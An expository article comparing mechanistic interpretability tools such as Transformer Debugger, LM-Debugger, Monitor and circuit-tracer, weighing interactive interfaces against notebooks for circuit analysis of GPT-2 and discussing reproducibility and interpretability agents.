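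Next, the user reads the explanations of the leading components. An explanation saying that a neuron responds to people's names helps show why the neuron is active in this sentence, but not why it favours one name over the other, so the user has to read the explanation and the score together.

The user can then ablate a component and see how the output changes. Removing L9H9 alone may change little because later heads compensate, so it makes sense to ablate several name movers together. Before reporting the result, the user should check what TDB substitutes for the ablated output.

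Asking why a head attends to a token helps to trace the circuit upstream. The backward pass normally starts from the output, but TDB's code can also start it from an activation inside the network, such as L9H9's attention from "to" to "Mary". It then scores earlier components by their influence on that attention weight. The S-inhibition heads should appear among these components, because they act on L9H9's query.

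Finally, the user runs the version in which Mary gives the drink, keeping "Mary" as the target and "John" as the distractor. L9H9 should now attend mainly to "John" and score against "Mary". If a neuron adds 0.5 to Mary's lead on both prompts, it probably isn't responding to who gave the drink. Comparing scores this way can suggest which activations to swap in activation patching, but it isn't patching itself, because no activation moves from one run to the other.

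### What limits TDB

TDB's library supports GPT-2 models, which differ greatly from the systems most people now want to explain. Adapting it to another architecture would require new code to run the model. Keeping TDB's other functions would also require autoencoders for that model and a new collection of top-activating passages and explanations.

The user has to set up and start both a server, which needs Python, and a viewer, which needs Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser). By default, the server accepts requests only from pages on the same computer, so anyone who hosts it remotely has to edit its settings. The server also depends on OpenAI keeping the stored data online.

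OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and the last code change to Transformer Debugger was on 4 June 2024, less than three months after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms. A later listing on the software directory SourcePulse, *Transformer Debugger*, shows the last change as a year old, marks the project as inactive, and counts no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding month. The code is open source, so other people can still adapt it.

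### Machine-written explanations as hypotheses

TDB's explanations grew out of a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. A language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second model, called the simulator, then predicts the neuron's activations on a text from the description alone. The description's score measures how closely these predictions follow the real activations.

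OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2. Willison (2023) noted in his link blog that OpenAI also grouped the descriptions by similarity and asked GPT-4 to label each group. GPT-4 based these labels on its own descriptions, so they are another step removed from the activations.

In 2023, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but these were only about one in 300 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability* mentions a bug in the MLPs' activation function that slightly changed the recorded activations. It also mentions that OpenAI used different methods for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, so accuracy figures for one model may not apply to the other.

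Scoring is less reliable in TDB than in the original work. The first simulator estimated all the activations in a passage at once, using the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens of its own prompt. OpenAI's production models no longer provided those probabilities in 2024, so TDB's default simulator asks the model to write out the activations as text. According to *Activation Server*, this is much slower, and the answer may not follow the expected format or copy the passage correctly. For many requests, the simulator logs an error and returns zero for every activation. These zeros look the same as a prediction that the neuron is inactive throughout, so a poor score may come from a formatting error rather than a bad explanation.

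An explanation can also fit a latent's strongest examples and still be useless for the prompt being studied. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini describes one latent in the tenth attention layer of GPT-2 small as "references to server architecture and configurations". Suppose the latent also responded weakly to restaurants, and this response raised the score for "Mary" after "gave a drink to". The description would still fit the strongest examples, but an analyst who relied on it would probably dismiss the latent as noise.

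Some feature descriptions are too vague to test. For example, a recent one on Neuronpedia for a feature in a Gemma 3 model is "common words or tokens", which could fit nearly any passage. Another recent description, "cute", is easier to test because we can predict from it where the feature should be active.

Even a perfect description of what activates a component leaves out what the component does. L9H9 and L10H7 both attend to "Mary" in the example, so the same description could fit both, but one raises Mary's score and the other lowers it. Similarly, the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for neuron descriptions measures only how well the descriptions predict which passages activate a neuron.

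An analyst can test an explanation by writing a few sentences that should activate the component and some similar ones that should not. If the component responds as predicted, ablating it on the original prompt will help show whether it affects the model's output there.

### LM-Debugger: MLP updates as words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built *LM-Debugger*, an interactive tool for GPT-2, two years before TDB. It multiplies each MLP neuron's output vector by the unembedding to find the tokens the neuron promotes. For each layer, it lists the ten neurons with the highest activations and the model's top tokens before and after the MLP's update.

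In one example, Geva and colleagues traced the prompt "This book is for" through a 24-layer GPT-2. Early readouts were mostly about a purpose, such as "example" or "sale". From layer 12 they shifted toward people, ending with words like "beginners" and "adults".

The tool doesn't display attention heads, which are the main components in the name task, but a user could still infer their effect. If "Mary" ranked low after one layer's MLP and high before the next layer's MLP, the attention layer in between must have made the change. Finding the responsible head would require another tool.

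LM-Debugger also lets users turn a neuron off, which sets its activation to zero, or on, which gives it the highest activation of any neuron in that layer. A search engine covers the tokens that every neuron promotes, so users can look for a concept without first finding a prompt that activates it.

For the prompt "My wife is working as a", the model's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for software-related words and turned on two neurons, about 0.002% of the total. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This shows that turning on the two neurons can push the model toward software jobs, but not that the model first predicted "nurse" because they were inactive.

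They also turned on five or six neurons at a time to make restaurant reviews more positive or negative. The tone changed as intended in the published examples, though the writing sometimes got worse. One positive continuation was "good, good food, good staff, good people".

### LM Transparency Tool: tracing information flow

Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) also included attention in *LM Transparency Tool*. Their interface draws a graph whose nodes are the representations of each token at each layer and whose edges are the operations that connect them. The tool starts from a token position's final representation and works backwards, keeping only the edges whose contribution exceeds a threshold that users can adjust.

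Clicking on an edge shows which head contributed most to it. For each head, the tool displays both the attention weights and a map of contributions. The map is useful because its values sum to the head's importance at that step, while attention weights always sum to one, even when the head hardly affects the result.

Clicking on an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most, which aren't necessarily the most active ones. The tool can also apply the logit lens after every attention layer and MLP, and list the tokens that a single head or neuron promotes or suppresses. In one example, the small model OPT-125m had to predict the end year of a war that began in 1732, and an MLP in a late layer promoted numbers above 32.

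According to Tufanov and colleagues, the underlying method is about 100 times faster than typical patching methods. It can find the important routes for every token position after a single forward pass. But the graph only estimates how much each part contributed in the normal run, so it helps choose what to patch quickly but can't replace patching.

The graph also starts from a representation rather than a contrast between two tokens, so for the example sentence it may include components that help the model produce *any* name.

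Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The tool records activations with TransformerLens, so adding a model that this library supports takes only a line or two in a settings file.

### Monitor and the problem of 9.8 and 9.11

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, released Monitor in October 2024. Monitor relies much more on written descriptions than TDB does. Transluce had a model describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. A trained scorer chose the best of several candidate descriptions for each neuron, and people annotated a subset of the neurons to check quality.

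Monitor groups active neurons by their descriptions, so a user sees concepts rather than a long list of numbers. In Transluce's best-known example, the model wrongly ranks 9.11 as bigger than 9.8. Monitor shows active neurons whose descriptions concern the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and when the user switches such neurons off, the model gives the right answer. These associations could explain the mistake, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

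The descriptions made this explanation easy to think of, and the intervention supports it better than the descriptions do. But if the model only slightly preferred the wrong answer, switching off unrelated neurons might also have changed its answer. An analyst should repeat the test on many pairs of numbers and compare the results with those from switching off equally active neurons that have other descriptions.

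### Circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Circuit-tracer, a library released in 2025, computes attribution graphs for open models from a prompt and a set of transcoders that the user supplies. It saves the graph for display in a browser, where the user can group and label the features. The library can also change a feature's activation while the model generates text, to test whether the feature has the effect that the graph predicts. It can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters if someone has trained transcoders for them.

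Its graphs show chains of features, which TDB users have to assemble from individual connections. But the standard graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't show why a head attends to a token, which TDB is meant to help explain.

Neuronpedia hosts these graphs alongside pages for individual features. Its creator, Johnny Lin, also contributed to the design of TDB's explanation simulator. Feature pages list the model that wrote each explanation and the method it used, which is often OpenAI's, so readers can tell an old description by a weak model from a newer one.

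By 2026, the site also offered steering, SAE evaluations and an API. A page called Assistant Axis covers a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Other additions include the Jacobian lens and the Qwen3-1.7B graphs with interpretable attention.

The site now has explanations for models as large as Gemma 3 27B, though many functions work only with some models. Its code is also public. SourcePulse's *neuronpedia* lists separate services for the website, for running models and for writing explanations, and recommends at least 16 GB of memory for a local copy.

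### How the tools compare

Using transcoder features requires a trained replacement network, while any transformer has neurons and heads. The choice of tool therefore depends partly on which models already have the necessary data.

| | TDB | LM-Debugger | LM Transparency Tool | Monitor | Circuit-tracer with Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Heads, MLP neurons, SAE latents | MLP neurons | Layers, heads, MLP neurons | MLP neurons, grouped by description | Transcoder features |
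| Lens | Not in the README | Logit lens before and after each MLP | Logit lens after each attention layer and MLP | Written descriptions instead | Jacobian lens on Neuronpedia, separate from the graphs |
| Attribution | Direct effects and activation times gradient | None; ranks neurons by activation | Information-flow graph | Influence of neurons on a chosen token | Attribution graph |
| Prompt comparison | Run both prompts | Run both prompts | Run both prompts | Run both prompts | Build two graphs |
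| Intervention | Ablate components | Turn neurons on or off | None in the published interface | Strengthen or switch off neurons | Change feature activations |
| Model coverage | GPT-2 | GPT-2; others with code changes | GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2; tested up to 30 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Up to 14 billion parameters, with transcoders |
| Status | Inactive; last recorded code change June 2024 | Open-source release, 2022 | Open-source release, 2024 | Public release, 2024 | On Neuronpedia's menu in 2026 |

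Some newer tools have no graphical interface. NeuronScope runs from a command line and can also connect to AI agents, which can request attributions and ablations. In a sample run on Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo". The output attributes 4.07 logits to L9H8 and 2.90 to L8H11.

The command doesn't specify a distractor, so these heads may be raising the scores of capital cities in general, including Paris. The same output ranks MLP neurons by how active they are, and a very active neuron may contribute nothing to "Tokyo". An agent that took both lists as the causes of the answer would make the same mistake as a person who uses TDB without checking what its scores measure.

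## Choosing between an interactive tool and a notebook

An interactive tool such as TDB is well suited to finding which heads make GPT-2 small continue the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Checking whether the same heads matter on 500 similar prompts requires code, which researchers often write in a notebook program such as Jupyter. A notebook is a document made of cells that run one at a time and show their results underneath.

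### The same job done both ways

In TDB, the analyst enters the sentence and the two names and gets a ranked list of components. In a notebook, a first ranking takes a few dozen lines of code to load the model, run the sentence while storing the activations, and compute each head's direct logit attribution. Someone who has done this before can copy most of the code from an old notebook, but a beginner may need a day.

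Patching is quick to compute. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed several libraries on a machine with H100 GPUs in *NNsight and NDIF*. TransformerLens took 9.0 seconds to load GPT2-XL and 0.2 seconds to patch a batch of 32 sentences from the name task. At that speed, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 500 pairs would take about eight minutes. The actual time would probably be shorter, because GPT-2 small has a twelfth as many parameters as GPT2-XL. In an interface that handles one prompt at a time, 500 prompts at a minute each would take more than eight hours, and the analyst would still have to copy out the numbers.

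The larger sample gives a more precise average. Across the eight sentences in the TransformerLens tutorial, the right name's lead has a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits. The standard error of the average is therefore about 0.5 logits, and would be about 0.06 with 500 equally varied sentences.

| | Interactive tool | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first result | Short once the tool is running | Short with old code to copy, long without it |
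| Operations available | Those the designers built | Anything the analyst can program |
| New kind of intervention | Changes to the server and usually the display | Often a function of a few lines |
| Many prompts | Usually one at a time | A loop |
| Model size | Whatever the tool supports | Whatever fits on the available GPUs, or larger models on a remote server |
| Sharing | A screenshot, or a link if the tool is online | A file that others may or may not be able to run |
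| Audit trail | Only what the tool logs | The final code, but not always the order in which it ran |

Some interactive tools run inside a notebook. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) recommends light visualization tools such as BertViz and Ecco for quick first checks there. CircuitsVis adds interactive attention displays to work done with TransformerLens.

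### Short feedback loops

Supporters of each approach claim it is faster. Analysts can start using TDB without writing code, but according to the TransformerLens tutorial, working in code can minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

They are probably both right, about different stages of an investigation. An interface is usually the better choice for questions its designers expected. By the fifth or sixth question, though, the analyst may want to do something the interface doesn't support, such as ablating a head only when it attends to a repeated name. In a notebook, this may take one more short cell, because the model and its activations are still in memory.

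Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its documentation, he describes his frustration with the open-source tools available to independent researchers and argues that many important problems need only a small model in a free-standing notebook. The tutorial says it sacrifices rigour for speed, and warns against both collecting data without a hypothesis and keeping a hypothesis that the data contradict.

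### Notebooks for large models

A notebook that loads its own model is impractical when the model doesn't fit on one machine. Anthropic built Garcon to solve this problem (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its server spreads the model over as many GPUs as needed, and researchers connect to it from a notebook or script.

With Garcon, the researcher chooses a named point inside the model and sends the server a function to run there. The function can save the activation, replace it or compute a summary. Summarizing on the server avoids moving huge amounts of data. For example, a function can keep only each neuron's ten strongest activations while the server processes millions of texts. By December 2021, the team used Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough for a notebook, because having the model already loaded on a server shortened the "time to first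 plot".

Garcon is internal to Anthropic, but its interface inspired the core of TransformerLens. The open-source library nnsight offers something similar to outside researchers. The user writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a block, and nothing runs until the block ends. The library then turns the code into a graph of operations and inserts it into the model's computation. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code set three MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

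Adding `remote=True` sends the same graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models loaded. In tests on OPT models, this saved time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Researchers can also keep the graph in version control as a text file, which records an intervention more exactly than a description in a paper does.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that users can't safely share one model through Garcon because it runs arbitrary code. Elhage and colleagues write that several users may share a server. Sharing a server may be acceptable among people who trust one another, but a public service needs stronger separation between users.

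A faster tool can also be less flexible. In its developers' tests, *vLLM-Lens* was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU, but they describe it as less flexible than nnsight and TransformerLens without further programming. They expected a planned version of nnsight to close the speed gap.

A model's size no longer rules out an interactive tool either. In October 2025, NDIF (2025) opened a public beta of Workbench, which lets people explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. The project's overview, *NDIF*, describes Workbench as suited to rapid exploration and teaching, nnsight to interventions, and NNterp to reproducible analysis across models.

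### What goes wrong in an interface

An interface fixes several choices before the user types anything, including the measure, the value that replaces an ablated output, and the minimum score shown on screen. Because the type of ablation matters so much, two tools could give different results for the same head without either having a bug. A display threshold can also hide a head that scores just below it on one prompt but would rank first on another.

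Generalizing from one striking example is a tempting error. The TransformerLens tutorial includes the sentence "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to", for which "Dan" leads "Sid" by 1.72 logits. If Dan gives the apple instead, "Sid" leads by 5.28. If ablating a head cut the correct name's lead by 2 logits, the model's preference would reverse in the first sentence, but the correct name would still lead by 3.28 in the second. An analyst who saw only one of the sentences could call the same head decisive or unimportant, depending on which one it was.

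Users also depend on stored data that they can't easily check. For example, an activation-function bug caused errors in OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 small. According to OpenAI's notice, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the median error was only 0.009, but one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

### What goes wrong in a notebook

A notebook shows its cells from top to bottom, but the analyst can run them in any order, and their effects stay in memory. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues give the example of a notebook where one cell sets a variable to 0 and the next adds 1 to it. If someone runs the second cell twice, the variable is 2, although running each cell once, in order, gives 1.

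This hidden state can ruin a circuit analysis without causing an error. Suppose an analyst attaches a PyTorch hook (a function that intercepts an activation) to switch off L9H9, looks at the result and deletes the cell. The hook stays attached until some code removes it, so every later experiment runs with L9H9 switched off, even though the finished notebook no longer shows the ablation.

Patching the wrong position also raises no error. If prompts differ in length and the software pads the shorter ones at the end, the last position in the array may be padding instead of the final "to". nnsight can check tensor shapes before running an experiment, but the activations at "gave" and "to" have the same shape, so that check can't detect a patch at the wrong word.

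The word "neuron" can refer to two different places in an MLP. By default, CircuitKIT, a library for circuit analysis, scores an MLP where it reads from and writes to the residual stream, which gives 768 units per layer in GPT-2 small. Another setting scores the 3,072 hidden units per layer that most researchers mean by neurons, so unit 412 refers to something different under each setting.

Notebooks also leave out failed attempts. An analyst who tries four measures on six sets of prompts has 24 results to choose from, and the saved notebook may contain only the best one. Jupyter numbers each execution, so gaps in the numbers give some idea of what is missing. Among notebooks with a clear execution order, Pimentel and colleagues found at least one gap in 76.9%, and the average gap covered about 13 executions. Many of these were probably harmless reruns, but the saved file doesn't show which.

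### How often published notebooks rerun

Pimentel and colleagues tried to execute 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub, running the cells in their recorded order. Only 24.11% finished without errors, and 4.03% produced the same results as the saved version. Missing software was the most common problem. Of the notebooks with a clear execution order, 36.36% had cells that were run in a different order from the one on the page.

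Cell order accounts for some of the failures. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the team revisited the question about two years later and raised the reproducibility rate from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different cell orders.

Notebooks attached to scientific papers do little better. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, installed all the declared software for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 (11.6%) ran without errors and 879 (8.5%) gave identical results. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, spent up to an hour fixing problems in each of 19 notebooks behind 2024 *Nature* papers and fully reproduced two. Eleven failed because data files were missing.

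A notebook that fails to run doesn't always contain bad code. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) tested 42,546 popular notebooks. About 81.5% failed as published, but the team judged only 21.3% to be beyond repair. Their repairs included replacing missing files with artificial data, which can make a notebook run but can't confirm its original findings. Pimentel and colleagues also note that their 24% is close to the 24.9% an earlier study found for code from computer systems research, so notebooks may be no worse than other research code.

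These figures cover notebooks in general, not interpretability work specifically. Missing data should be less of a problem in an analysis of GPT-2 small, because the model is public and the prompts can be part of the code, but unrecorded software versions and hidden notebook state are just as likely.

The standard precaution is to restart the notebook and run everything from the top. Participants in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) did this when they no longer trusted the notebook's state, but it is inconvenient with large datasets. Reloading a large model is similarly inconvenient. *Plainbook* (2026) describes a notebook that enforces the order of cells by always starting each one from the state that the previous cell produced. It saves checkpoints to avoid repeating earlier work.

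### No controlled comparison

None of the tool papers and surveys discussed so far reports a controlled comparison between analysts using an interface and analysts using a notebook. The closest is a small evaluation in *Know-MRI* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit that offers both. Ten interpretability researchers from outside the project used six toolkits freely and rated each on four qualities, including user-friendliness, and Know-MRI scored well.

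The evaluation is weak evidence on whether to use an interactive tool or a notebook. Know-MRI's developers ran it, the participants rated whole toolkits, and nobody measured whether they reached correct conclusions or how long they took. A better study could use Tracr, which Nakauchi describes as a way to compile a known program into a transformer. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to an interactive tool or a notebook and count their mistakes.

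### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can now write analysis code and call the lens and patching tools, which reduces the main drawback of working in a notebook. Developers have started to build for these agents. In August 2026, Lin released the software behind Neuronpedia's circuit tracing, Jacobian lens and steering, and offered it to users "and your agents" (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026).

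*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent explains circuits. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts. It could use the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a tool for finding token positions. In each round, it studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments, including new prompts. It then described what each component did, and the same model grouped the components by function.

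Across six tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass.

Some of the apparent success may come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles, though it put L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads, and Wang and colleagues' circuit has neither in that group. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

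To test whether the agent used the evidence, the team mixed real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. This drop means that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Memory may have helped at lower noise levels, but the real pattern could also still have been visible.

The published answers had faults too. An earlier paper had labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues found that, on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A benchmark that treats the old label as correct would penalize an agent for reporting this discrepancy.

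They therefore proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The test scores a grouping higher when heads within a group are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the researchers' own groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

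Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so the finding that autonomy didn't help may not hold for newer models. Memorization could get worse as more circuit papers enter the training data. Agents also make it easy to try dozens of analyses, so unrecorded failures become a bigger problem unless the software logs every call.

### CircuitKIT as a scripted pipeline

CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, replaces much of the custom code with a fixed sequence of steps. It builds on TransformerLens and offers thirteen methods for finding circuits. The team has tested six of them across several model families. Four lines of Python can load a model, find a circuit and run six kinds of test on it. Users can also run the same analysis from a settings file under version control.

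The saved circuit records the model, the task, the method, its settings and every component's score, so another researcher can see which choices produced the circuit and test it without repeating the search.

Before the search, CircuitKIT can grade a dataset green, yellow or red. It checks, among other things, whether the paired prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the model usually gives the right answer, and whether the logit difference is large enough to study. By default, it drops misaligned pairs. These checks would prevent some of the silent errors described above.

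The defaults in a pipeline this short are easy to accept without thinking, as they are in an interface. The record shows the defaults afterwards, but someone still has to decide whether they suit the question.

### From exploration to a fixed analysis

For the job at the start of this section, a sensible order of work is:

1. Explore five to ten prompts in an interface, with each name as the right answer equally often. Write down a prediction that could fail, such as "L9H9 raises the recipient's score on at least 90% of prompts".
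2. Put the choices into a settings file before seeing more results. It should name the model version, the 500 prompt pairs, the measure, the ablation, the exact hook and the token position. The exploratory prompts should not be among the 500.
3. Reproduce the interface's result for one prompt in code. If the numbers differ, find out why before going on. Common causes are the start marker, the treatment of normalization and the value used for ablation.
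4. Test the code on cases with known answers. Patching a prompt with its own activations should change nothing, and printing the token at the patched position will catch an off-by-one error.
5. Run all 500 pairs and save the result for each one. Report the spread and the results by template as well as the average.
6. Keep a log of every variation, including those that failed. If an agent does the work, save its tool calls automatically.
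7. Restart the notebook in a clean environment with fixed software versions, and run it from top to bottom. Publish the code, prompts, settings and saved results together.
8. Return to the interface with the prompts on which the prediction failed. Treat any explanation that emerges as a new hypothesis, and test it in code on new prompts.
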